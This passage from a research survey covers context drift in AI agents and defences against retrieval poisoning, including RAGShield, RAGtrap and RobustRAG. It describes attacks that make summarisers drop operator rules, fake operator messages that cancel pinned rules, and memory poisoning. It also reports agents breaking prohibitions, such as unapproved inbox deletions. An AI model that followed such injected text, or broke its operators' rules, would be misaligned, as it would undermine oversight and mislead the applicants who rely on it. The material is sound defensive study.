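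They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues found much lower retention, 17% on average, but they mostly used smaller open-weight models and inserted the instructions into conversations about other things. The 81% is probably closer to what people get from a good coding agent. But losing more than a third of the prohibitions is still a serious problem for anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

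### Pages that change after the check

Compaction changes the system's copy of the information, whereas in source drift the original changes and the copy stays the same. The two figures given earlier for how common source drift is, more than three quarters from Jones and colleagues and 16.0% from *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, come from studies that measured different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. The first is a poor guide to how many citations have become wrong, because a page can change in many ways and still contain the cited fact. The second is a closer measure because it counts only addresses that no longer serve the cited content, but it leaves out pages that kept the cited passage and added a correction below it.

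If the lower figure of 16% built up steadily over about three years, a little under 6% of the sources failed each year. At that rate, an agency whose assistant relies on 200 outside pages would lose roughly 11 a year, or nearly one a month. If the agency checks the pages once a year, a failed page will go unnoticed for six months on average. With monthly checks, that falls to about two weeks.

Real changes arrive unevenly. Benefit limits tend to change on a date set in advance, so the agency's own pages could all be correct on December 31 and all be out of date the next morning. Storing an expiry date with each figure would help more there than checking often. For pages that other people control, the operator has to fetch the page again and compare it. Pinning a source by its hash, covered in the next section, will reveal any change but not whether it matters.

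Summaries and saved notes make source drift harder to notice. Suppose the assistant saved the $15,000 limit in a note about the applicant's case before the January increase. The note still contains the old figure after the agency updates its page and index. Unless the software saved the page's address and a date with the note, nothing connects it to the page that changed.

### Does drift keep growing?

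Dongre and colleagues tested whether drift grows without limit by comparing each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for a model that sticks to the user's goal. GPT-4.1 received the same conversation along with the user's original goal.

Their measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and increases as they differ. If q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y and p(y) is the reference model's, then

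D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two options, asking about children and quoting a limit straight away. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tested model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Dongre and colleagues describe how divergence changes from one turn to the next with this recurrence:

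D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change, η is random variation within fixed limits, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The long-run outcome depends mainly on g. If g becomes negative when divergence is high, the model tends to move back towards the goal.

For a simple example, leave out the noise and the reminders and let g(D) = 0.1 − 0.2D. The recurrence becomes

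D(t+1) = 0.8 D(t) + 0.1

Starting from zero, divergence goes to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and approaches 0.5, where the pull of 0.2 × 0.5 cancels the 0.1 added each turn. A reminder that takes off 0.05 every turn halves the added term, which also halves the level divergence approaches, to 0.25. A single reminder pushes divergence below 0.5, but the gap shrinks by a fifth each turn, so about half the benefit is gone after three turns. If the multiplier were 1 instead of 0.8, nothing would pull the model back, and divergence would rise by 0.1 every turn without limit.

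The experiments used Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B, in conversations of roughly eight to ten turns. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user pushed for a chattier one. In the other, it played a customer who was shopping or booking flights. Divergence fluctuated but did not climb steadily. This is decent evidence against runaway drift over ten turns, but we can't tell from it what happens over several hundred.

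The evidence for a force pulling the model back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, with the change in divergence equal to a + bD, and took a negative b as a sign of the pull. In the example above, b is −0.2. But if divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last, b would come out near −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by one closer to the average. For Llama 70B, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For Llama 8B with reminders it was −2.44, which, taken literally, would mean swings that get bigger every turn. These fits are consistent with divergence staying roughly level, but they don't show why it did.

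*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer sessions and also found an early shift that then levelled off. The researchers collected 57 real agent sessions, mostly coding, then copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. In a new chat, models tend to reply that they have no preferences, but after a long coding session many name one. On one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant style on a 3-point scale. The shift was often present at the first point measured and tended to persist rather than grow. However, this is a change in manner, and a model can become chattier without forgetting anything.

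Other kinds of drift do get worse. In Serval's ledger, the model also had to flag records it had already processed, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

The difference probably depends on whether the original instruction is still in the context. Dongre and colleagues kept the whole conversation available, so the model could always return to the goal. Once a summary drops a rule, the next summary has no copy to restore it from. This is like changing the 0.8 to a 1, so losses can only add up until no rules are left.

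### What reduces drift

The table gives the measured effects of six remedies. The measurements come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule once after compaction | Wang and colleagues, inbox | Unapproved deletions in 30% of sessions | 13% |
| Keep the rule outside the summarised text | Chen, seven models | Rule broken in 30% of episodes | 0% |
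| Keep an automatic list of the user's instructions | Wang and colleagues, three settings | About 54% of answers comply | 93% to 96% |
| Supply the exact current value at each step | Serval, ledger with irrelevant text | Counter wrong in 15 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Copy the evidence into a short new prompt | Du and colleagues, Mistral 7B at 26,250 tokens | 35.5% correct | 66.7% |
| Have code store and carry out the plan | Arjmandi, one game | Plan abandoned at essentially every step | Never abandoned |

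Reminders are the easiest to add and have the most mixed results. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations, and average divergence fell by 6% to 12%. They describe the long-run level of divergence as falling consistently, but their fitted level for Llama 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In Serval's ledger, all the rules were repeated before every step in eight runs, and in each one the model made mistakes in spotting repeated records within 25 steps. A short reminder of the current count worked much better. That suggests a reminder should contain the fact the model needs next, though the finding comes from one small model.

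Keeping rules out of the summary deals more directly with compaction. Chen's version, called pinning, puts the original wording back into the context after each compaction. It added about 47 tokens and did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, against 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Operators can get the same protection by putting a rule in the system message, if their software leaves that message out of compaction. The system message won't protect details the user provides, such as the applicant's two children.

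To identify what to pin, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. The "without" figure in the table is worse than it looks, because each test question had two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%.

Systems can also store important facts in records outside the context, and the results depend on whether the software or the model has to look them up. Serval's software gave the model the correct count every time. Salle and colleagues instead saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent the file's location. This did not improve the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on paper replication, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete record seems to be of little use if the model has to detect that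 something is missing from its context before it checks the record.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, went further and moved the plan itself into ordinary code. The model could propose steps, but the code stored the plan and determined what counted as done. When Arjmandi removed this plan store, the agent went from never abandoning its plan to abandoning it almost constantly. The result rests on very few runs of one game, and the agent did not complete a level in any of its 52 runs, so the plans it followed may not have been good.

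Starting a fresh session removes the accumulated text. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt, which nearly doubled Mistral's score on school maths. The same method improved GPT-4o's score on a standard long-context test by up to 4 points. It only works if the model copies the right evidence, because the model can't use anything it leaves out. Starting a new session from a summary is a less complete reset. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not reliably restore the assistant's usual manner, whereas one short scripted exchange about its role did so in nearly every model they tried.

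Code can also enforce a rule directly. An email program could block deletions until the user presses a button, and a benefits form could hide a limit until someone enters the household size. Summarizing the context can't remove such a check, because the check was never in the context. In Arjmandi's system, code determined which object each action affected, and errors about which object to act on stayed at zero even without the prompt feature designed to prevent them. But this only works for rules that a program can test. A request to be tactful with bereaved applicants has to stay in the context, where it can still drift.

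### When injected text is saved

Compaction and memory can make an injection last longer. Once a saved summary contains the false $65,000 limit, deleting the planted passage from the collection won't remove the limit from the summary, and a filter that checks retrieved passages won't check the summary. This is called memory poisoning. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated in 2025 that indirect prompt injection can plant such text in an agent's long-term memory.

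One of Serval's experiments suggests how a model treats a falsehood in its own record, although no attacker was involved. Partway through the ledger, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's previous answers to a value 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When software that had kept its own count reminded the model of the true number before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. A benefits assistant has no such protection unless the operator stores the official limit somewhere the assistant's notes can't overwrite.

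Menon and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a better model may not solve this. If an operator uses a cheap model for routine work and passes difficult cases to a stronger one, the stronger model receives the cheap one's history, including anything an attacker inserted. Several models that kept to their goal on their own drifted from it when they inherited a bad history, even though the bad decisions in it were plainly visible.

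An attacker can also use compaction to remove one of the operator's rules. Chen tested an attack in which content from a tool or document leads the summariser to leave the rule out. The attacker only needs to get text into something the agent reads before the next compaction, and then have someone request the forbidden action. GLM-5.1, which had kept every rule in ordinary compaction, broke the rules in 22% of episodes under a fixed version of the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted that version completely. But when Chen tried several variants and kept the most effective one for each model, violations on the organisation-specific rules alone reached 65% for Claude, 85% for GLM and 100% for DeepSeek.

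This attack is hard to spot afterwards because the summary is missing a rule but contains no suspicious instruction. Labelling outside text as untrusted did not help either. In Chen's test of such a label, agents still broke the rules 45% of the time, because the label can't restore a rule that the summary has already lost. Pinning reduced violations to zero against the fixed attack, but they rose to 17% when a message claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules. Stating in the pinned text that nothing in the conversation could override it only lowered violations to 10%. The model couldn't reliably tell the operator's words from an imitation, since both reached it as text in the same context. Chen concludes that the operator's authority has to come through a separate channel that outside text can't reach.

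The same applies to saved notes. If the software records where each note came from and when, it can later delete every note that came from a poisoned page, or recheck those whose source has changed. The model can't be relied on to keep this record, because its summaries can drop the name of a source as easily as they drop a rule. The software has to attach the record when the text first arrives and preserve it through every compaction. Even then, the record can be lost when one agent passes work to another.

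## The case for admitting only verified references

A verified reference is a source that a pipeline admits only after checking its origin and, ideally, its exact content. In the benefits example, the assistant would read only the agency's own pages, so the planted $65,000 passage would never enter the collection, however closely it matched the question.

The best argument for this approach is that an attacker can keep rewriting text until it passes a content filter. Patil calls this an arms race and contrasts it with checking a digital signature, which is either valid or not. An attacker who lacks the secret key can't pass that check by rewording the text.

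The argument is even stronger for planted falsehoods, which may contain nothing for a filter to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to an AI agent's memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. A screening program that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360 false statements, which made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. To recognise the wrong number, the program would have needed access to the right one. Software can, however, record which channel a text arrived through without checking whether the text is true.

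Verifying references still requires someone to decide which sources to trust, but they decide once per source instead of once per passage. An attacker can't force a new decision by writing another passage. The protection depends on what the verification covers, which ranges from the name of a website to the exact words of an answer.

### Approved sites, chosen files and known addresses

The loosest version is an allowlist, a list of websites the system may read. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a setting that accepts up to 100 domains, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a similar one. The benefits agency could allow only its own domain and block the rest of the web.

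Approving a domain can admit more than the operator intended. Anthropic's setting automatically includes subdomains, so if the agency ran a public forum on one of them, the assistant could read that too. Anthropic warns that a lookalike letter from another alphabet can get a fake domain past a filter. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a link to an approved site may redirect to a different one.

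Domains also change owners. *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz's paper on cleaning up poisoned collections, cites a study of two public image datasets that listed their pictures by web address. Some of the domains had expired, and an attacker could have registered enough of them for $60 to control 0.01% of each dataset.

In a closed collection, the user chooses each document. Google's Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, works this way. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, chat answers draw only on the user's sources, and a checkbox includes or excludes each one. But users can choose documents without reading them. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* describes a research feature that can browse hundreds of websites and lets the user import all the results at once.

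The documents can also change after the user has chosen them. Gemini Notebook updates files from Google Drive every few minutes. Before May 2026, users had to update them by hand, according to Google's *Keep your sources up to date with automatic Drive syncing in NotebookLM* (2026). Automatic updates remove stale copies, but they also let anyone who can edit a shared file change the notebook's answers without the user approving the new text.

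Some systems restrict which exact web addresses an agent may open. Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have appeared in the conversation, including in earlier search results. OpenAI checks each address against an independent index of the public web. If the address isn't in the index, the system either has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning before opening it.

These rules are mainly meant to prevent leaks. Without them, an injected instruction could make a model put an applicant's ID number into a web address and send it to the attacker's server. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that Anthropic's rule can fail because developers often paste untrusted text into the user's message, where any address counts as already seen. OpenAI says its check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. Address rules do little to keep falsehoods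 out, because a known address can still serve planted text.

### Pinning and signing the text

Hash pinning ties approval to a document's exact text. The operator approves a document and stores its hash, and the software rejects any copy with a different hash.

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a filter based on this idea with an assistant for UK building rules. The filter used a list of the official documents and their hashes, and withheld passages from any document not on the list. Without defences, five planted passages per question made the assistant give the attacker's figure on 33 of 150 questions. On an unpoisoned collection, the filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main set-up, but a variant that handled part of the system differently lost 32 percentage points.

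The filter also let through text derived from documents that were not on the list. The system, LightRAG, automatically builds a graph of the things its documents mention and the relations between them, with a written description of each. The filter did not check these descriptions, which carried no record of their source. When Yingyan He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where the test could measure this. Planted text got in the same way. An operator therefore has to check documents before the software builds an index, a graph or summaries from them, because a later check on passages may miss text derived from a rejected document.

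Pinning and signing differ in who can approve a change. When the agency raises its income limit, the new page doesn't match the pinned hash, so the operator has to approve it. With signatures, the agency signs the new page and the assistant can use it immediately. However, a valid signature does not show that a page is current. Last year's page with the $15,000 limit still has a valid signature, so the software also needs a way to identify the latest version.

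Few publishers sign their documents. The US Government Publishing Office signs documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Patil notes that most government documents have no signing system.

Signed packages are starting to appear elsewhere. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) packaged four professional reports with their evidence, a list of hashes, and signature files from both the producer and the approver. The hashes matched the contents of all four packages. However, Rhodes and Kang did not test whether reading software would check the signatures against a list of trusted signers, and a signature gives no protection unless something checks it.

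### Checking quotations in the answer

A model can misreport a verified source, so the strictest systems also restrict the answer by requiring quotations that ordinary code can find in the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), for example, describes question answering for researchers in which the model may only extract exact passages.

A less restrictive approach lets the model make claims but throws out any claim without a valid quotation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which code keeps a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken stretch of the cited passage. The code ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. If no finding passes all the checks, the system gives no verdict. It also rejects numerical comparisons that mix time periods, a rule that would stop a benefits assistant from comparing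 this year's income with last year's limit.

Commercial products offer some of this verification. Anthropic's *Citations* feature takes quoted text directly from the supplied document, so every citation points to a real place in it. But Anthropic does not guarantee that every value in an answer has a citation, and advises developers to have their own code check for missing ones.

Checking quotations against their sources works at large scale, with some false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a check on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% appeared word for word in the source. Some genuine quotations failed the check because of how the database stored quotation marks. A match doesn't prove that the quotation supports the claim.

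It also doesn't prove that the source is right. An assistant that quotes "the limit is $65,000" from the planted passage would pass all of these checks, so they work only alongside control over which sources get in. They can help with context drift, though, because code that compares the final answer with the original page will catch a figure that a summary has garbled.

### How RAGShield combines the checks

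RAGShield is Patil's design for government RAG systems. The first version, from April 2026, is the one that relies on verified sources, while Kapelinski and Kreutz note that a later version of the paper addresses a different problem. In the first version, each document d carries an attestation, which is a record of where it came from:

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

| Field | Meaning | For the agency's income limit page |
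|---|---|---|
| h | Hash of the cleaned text | Changes if the visible figure changes |
| s | Source | The benefits agency |
| τ | Trust level of the source | 0.8, for an official agency publication |
| k | Identifier of the signing key | The agency's key |
| t | Time | The date and time of the record |
| σ | Signature over h, s and t | Valid only if made with the agency's secret key |

The trust level is 1.0 for laws and the Federal Register, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports and memos between agencies, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. Because the signature does not cover this number, the software should work it out from the source. Otherwise, someone who can edit the records could raise a document's trust level without invalidating its signature.

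Before computing the hash, RAGShield removes hidden text. It then measures how much it removed:

δ = 1 − (length after cleaning) / (length before cleaning)

RAGShield blocks a document if δ is above 0.20 and flags it if δ is above 0.05. A 2,000-character page with 300 hidden characters has a δ of 0.15, so RAGShield would flag it. One hidden sentence in a long report would fall below both thresholds. It would not change the hash either, because the hash covers only the cleaned text. So the design is safe only if the model receives the cleaned text and never the original file. Patil's prototype removed zero-width characters but not the other kinds of hidden text.

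RAGShield also changes how the system ranks passages, multiplying similarity by trust:

score = sim × τ^α

The exponent α controls how much trust matters. At 0 it has no effect, and Patil's main test used 1. Applied to the benefits example, with the planted passage unsigned, that setting gives these scores:

| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to apply and what proof of income to bring | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.688 |
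| What counts as income | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.672 |
| Agency's own: the limit is $15,000 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.656 |
| Planted: the limit is $65,000 | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.083 |

The model now receives the right figure instead of the false one. An unsigned passage can never score above 0.1, and an agency page scores higher than that whenever its similarity is above 0.125. As long as the collection has enough official pages on roughly the right subject, this ranking works almost like a ban on unsigned text. For sensitive questions, RAGShield also excludes passages below a minimum trust level, which is 0.8 for legal and medical questions and 0.6 for financial ones.

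Weaker preferences for credible documents have worked less well. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku tested a system for security analysts that scores documents for trust when they are added and ranks them partly by credibility. When 90 of 300 documents were poisoned, the typical number of poisoned passages in the top five fell only from about three to two.

Karunanidhi explains why it is hard to find a setting in between. The memory system in that study added a trust bonus to the similarity score. At the default setting, the bonus could overcome a similarity lead of up to 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by being worded like the questions, so the defence had no statistically detectable effect. A larger bonus worked, but only by shutting out all untrusted text. When the correct information came from an untrusted channel, the system retrieved it for none of the 120 questions. Karunanidhi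 suggests limiting how many places untrusted text can fill in the context, but has not built this.

If a trust bonus protects people only when it is large enough to exclude untrusted text, operators may as well exclude that text openly. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) makes this a formal rule for certified retrieval. The system can use similarity to help decide where to look, but no score can certify a statement. A certified statement must come directly from an admitted source or follow from such statements by declared rules, with a record of each step. For example, the system could certify the limit for a family of three if the agency's pages gave a base limit and an amount per child.

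Wang and Wu prove that replacing every learned component, including the embedding model, leaves the test for certification unchanged. An attacker's passage could rank first for every question and still not count as certified. However, a bad embedding model could stop the system from finding the certified statement it needs. Their proof that certified statements are true assumes that the sources and rules are correct. The design is mathematical and has not yet been tested in experiments.

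RAGShield uses trust labels to handle mixed text. Each passage inherits its document's label, and a context takes the label of its least trusted passage. If the assistant reads two agency pages and a public comment, the whole context and the answer both get the comment's label. Patil proves that no later step can raise a label, though the proof doesn't show that the original label was right.

The same rule could help with the saved notes from the last section. If an agent summarised an outside page, the summary would keep the page's label instead of passing as the agent's own work. The drawback is that labels can only get worse, so one public comment early in a long run would lower the label of everything the agent derived from that comment.

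### The test against outsiders

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table covers the 33 attack documents that did not involve an insider. Its percentages are the share of questions on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Documents | No defence | Attestation check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with no attestation | 15 | 13.0% | 0% |
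| Documents with forged signatures | 10 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Documents with hidden text | 8 | 8.5% | 0% |

Zero out of 200 questions is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9%. The other 30 documents passed the signature check because they came from simulated insiders with valid keys. A later section covers them.

The first two zeros were almost guaranteed, because the software rejects documents without a valid signature and none of those 25 documents had one. The test confirms that the rejection code works but provides little evidence of how well a real signing system would work. Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, which uses one secret key both to create a code and to check it, whereas a real digital signature uses separate keys. The result for hidden text is also limited, since the prototype removed only zero-width characters.

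The attacks were also weak, succeeding on at most 13% of questions without a defence, compared with 97% in the PoisonedRAG experiment. Their weakness matters less for a signature check than for a content filter, because the check rejects any unsigned document, however persuasive. But the test does not show that operators need signatures to stop outsiders, because a simulated version of RobustRAG, a defence that compares answers from separate passages, held the same three attacks to a success rate of 0.5% or less.

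### When only some documents have attestations

Few agencies could start with every document signed, so the protection from partial coverage matters. Patil offers a bound for it. If a share p of the documents has valid attestations and the attacker cannot forge signatures, then

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × (attack success rate without the defence)

If 90% of documents are attested, admitting only attested documents would cut the success rate of attacks to at most a tenth of its former level. This bound comes from blocking documents on entry and does not rely on the trust-weighted ranking.

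The first step of the proof is that RAGShield rejects everything the attacker adds, because none of it has a valid signature. The second is that the attacker can poison only the unattested share of the collection, so the attacker's success must shrink in proportion to that share. The second step does not follow, because the system picks the passages closest to the question, and an attacker writes passages to be close. It would make sense if the system picked passages at random.

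The PoisonedRAG experiment is a counterexample. Zou and colleagues planted 500 passages among 2,681,468 genuine ones. Suppose every genuine passage had an attestation but the system still accepted unsigned text. Then 1 − p would be 500 / 2,681,968, and the bound would limit the attack success rate to about 0.019%. The actual rate was 97%, and attesting the genuine passages would not have changed it, since the planted ones would still have ranked highest.

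The single-passage attacks described earlier showed that an attacker may not need five passages per question. In Yingyan He's test, the system retrieved poisoned text every time with only one planted passage, although the attack succeeded more often with more passages. Adding a million attested documents on other subjects would not prevent that retrieval.

A proportional bound could hold if each question depended on one document, people asked about all documents equally often, and an attacker could change only the unattested documents and could not make them match other questions. A share 1 − p of the questions would then be at risk. But real attackers choose their targets, and they can rewrite an unattested page about office hours to give a false income limit.

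The risk also depends on how the system handles new unsigned documents. If it rejects them all, an outsider cannot add anything, whatever the value of p, and the remaining danger is in the old unsigned documents. If it accepts them, even a p of 0.999 gives no guarantee for a particular question. The trust-weighted ranking might still push a planted passage out of the top results, but that is a separate defence, which the bound does not cover.

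The simplest case is p = 1, where the system admits only documents with a valid attestation. An outsider who can't forge a signature then can't add anything to the collection, so poisoning from outside has a success rate of zero however persuasive the passage is, which no content filter can guarantee.

The guarantee covers only text that has to pass the check. An applicant's uploaded letter, an email or the output of an outside calculator will not have the agency's signature. The LightRAG descriptions show how text can also get around a check inside the system. To get the full benefit of p = 1, an operator has to list every route into the context and either check or close each one.

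Signing everything already in a collection is a risky way to reach p = 1, because it would also approve any poisoned documents. When Patil planted false documents before switching on the full version of RAGShield, the attack success rate was still zero with 2% of the documents poisoned, but it was 12.9% with 10% poisoned.

Patil proposes raising trust in steps for documents without signatures. A page that the system has only fetched over a secure connection gets a trust level of at most 0.5. Pinning its hash raises the maximum to 0.6, and confirming it against several official sources raises it to 0.8. Under RAGShield's cut-offs, a pinned page could help answer a financial question but not a legal or medical one. Patil designed these levels but did not implement them.

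### Removing a bad source

Even a careful operator may discover that an approved source was bad, perhaps because someone broke into its website. Deleting only the passage that caused a complaint leaves the source's other passages in the collection. Kapelinski and Kreutz built RAGtrap to find and remove those too.

When text enters the collection, RAGtrap records each passage's web address and supplier, a hash of its exact text, the time, and the results of any automatic checks. It signs each record so that later changes will show. It also keeps two indexes, one from each hash to the matching passages and one from each supplier to everything it supplied.

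In the benefits case, the agency would hash the passage with the $65,000 limit and use the first index to find the supplier's name. If staff confirmed that the supplier was compromised, the second index would list every passage from that supplier. RAGtrap would then delete those passages and refuse any new ones. None of these steps requires a language model to judge the text.

Kapelinski and Kreutz compared deleting passages by supplier with deleting every document that contained a poisoned passage. They created 206 documents, each mixing genuine passages with three planted ones. Deleting whole documents removed 1,290 passages, 672 of them genuine. Deleting by supplier removed only the 618 planted passages.

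That perfect result depends on the source labels, which assigned all the planted passages to one supplier and the genuine ones to others. A real attacker could publish through several websites, and the operator would have to identify each one. An attacker could also edit a shared source such as Wikipedia. If the records named only Wikipedia as the supplier, removing the attacker's text would mean removing all the genuine Wikipedia passages too.

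Tracing a passage also requires its exact text. In a test with 500 poisoned passages, RAGtrap traced 99% when the text was unchanged, 69% when Kapelinski and Kreutz randomly rewrote 30% of the passages, and 50% when they rewrote half. It never named the wrong supplier. Logging the identifiers of the passages used for each answer avoids this problem, because investigators can then look up the stored originals instead of working from a copy. The agency could use the same log to find the applicants whom the assistant had told about the $65,000 limit.

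RAGtrap does not detect poisoning, so it can act only after a person or another program identifies a suspicious passage or source. Deleting a passage leaves copies in stored answers and saved notes, which the rest of the system has to clear.

### Which kinds of drift pinning can stop

Hash pinning is useful against attackers who wait for approval and then alter a page, but much less useful against most other kinds of drift.

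| Change | What hash pinning does |
|---|---|
| An attacker alters an approved page | Rejects the altered page |
| The publisher corrects or updates the page | Rejects it until someone approves the new version |
| The page disappears | Helps only if the operator kept a copy |
| The law changes but the page does not | Nothing |
| A summary drops or distorts a fact | Nothing |
| The model uses a long context badly | Nothing |

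The operator has to choose between using a stored copy and fetching the page again. A stored copy always matches its hash, so pinning gives no warning when the copy goes out of date. If the assistant fetches the live page, a hash mismatch reveals an update, but the assistant then has no approved page until someone reviews the new version.

The agency could answer from the stored copy while another program checks the live page and alerts staff to changes. An expiry date would limit how long an outdated copy stays in use if their review is delayed. This approach still depends on staff reviewing changes promptly. A later section discusses what restricted systems lose in freshness and coverage.

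Hash pinning is different from Chen's pinning, described in the last section, which puts an operator's rule back into the context after each compaction. A hash protects a source document but not what the model later does with it. The software could store the page's hash with any note the model makes from it, and discard the note when the page changes. That would remove a saved note with an old income limit, but it would not restore the fact that the applicant has two children, because she mentioned them in the conversation and no source document contains them.

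## The case for open retrieval with filtering and voting

Most writing about benefits has no signature. A charity's guide to appeals, a news report on a court ruling and a forum post about a broken online form could all help an applicant, but an assistant restricted to verified references would read none of them. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the trust bonus that kept out false statements also kept out correct information from untrusted channels.

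Supporters of open retrieval would let the assistant read widely, accepting that some planted text will get in. They try to keep a few bad passages from deciding the answer, either by voting across passages or by filtering out text that doesn't belong.

### Answering from each passage separately

In standard RAG, all the retrieved passages share one context, so one planted instruction can affect what the model does with the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to prevent this. It works in four steps:

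1. The system retrieves k passages as usual, ten in most of the tests.
2. It puts each passage, or each small group of passages, into its own context with the question.
3. The model answers from each context, or replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant.
4. Software combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can contribute.

Xiang and colleagues call this "isolate-then-aggregate". A planted passage can corrupt the answer the model draws from it, but it can't affect the answers drawn from the other nine. The method therefore works against both injected instructions and planted falsehoods without needing to detect either.

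For multiple-choice questions, step 4 is an ordinary vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "$15,000" and "the limit is $15,000 a year". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the ones that appear too rarely. With ten usable answers and the default settings for short questions, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, so it drops a figure found in only one planted passage. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without their counts, so if a wrong figure also remains, the model's input doesn't show which figure was more common.

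Another version combines the answers token by token. The model calculates next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and the software adds them up for each token. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, however forcefully it is worded.

### How many planted passages a vote survives

Suppose the benefits assistant searches the web and finds ten pages that state the income limit. Seven give the correct $15,000, and three still give last year's $14,400. An attacker then replaces some of the seven correct pages.

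| Pages replaced | Votes if the attacker backs $14,400 | Votes if the attacker backs $65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 0, with 3 for $14,400 |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | 6 to 1, with 3 for $14,400 |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | 5 to 2, with 3 for $14,400 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 3, with 3 for $14,400 |
| 4 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 4, with 3 for $14,400 |

If an attacker promotes a wrong answer that some honest pages already contain, the right answer still wins the vote after the attacker replaces one page but ties after two. An attacker who wants the assistant to say $65,000 has to replace four pages to win, because no honest page contains that figure.

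For the general condition, count only the pages the attacker hasn't touched. Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer, b the number for the runner-up, and r the number of planted pages. The leading answer is certain to win if

a − b > r

With one page replaced, the untouched votes are 6 to 3, and the lead of 3 is greater than the number of replaced pages. With two replaced, the untouched votes are 5 to 3, and the lead of 2 only equals that number.

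An attacker who can only add pages has less control, because new pages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the two lowest-ranked pages both gave the outdated figure, the votes from the remaining original pages would be 7 to 1, and two planted pages couldn't change the result.

### What a certificate covers

A defence has certified robustness on a question if someone can prove that no attack within a stated limit will lower the answer's quality below a certain level. The voting condition is a simple proof of this kind. It holds even against adaptive attacks, because it doesn't depend on what the planted pages contain or what the attacker knows.

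Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a collection about current events, using the small model Mistral 7B. With no attack, it answered 71% correctly, against 69% for standard RAG. With one planted passage in ten, they could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions.

The certified 38% accuracy is a minimum. In attack tests, the system still answered 72% of questions correctly, while standard RAG answered 5% correctly under prompt injection and 16% under poisoning. The true worst case lies between 38% and 72%, because the proof can fail on questions that no attack would change, and stronger attacks than those tested may exist.

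The certificate holds only up to the stated number of planted passages. Certified accuracy fell as that number rose, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were planted. Calculating certified accuracy requires a clean set of passages and the correct answer, and an operator has neither when an applicant asks a question. It therefore describes performance on a test set and can't guarantee the particular answer an applicant receives.

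If the winner of a live vote leads by more than 2r, an operator can still conclude that r planted pages cannot have changed which answer won. But voting does not protect against source drift and can make it worse, because honest pages can be wrong too. When the agency raises its limit to $15,600 in January, much of the web will still give $15,000 for a while, and a vote will favour the old figure even without an attacker.

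### Contradictions and search rank

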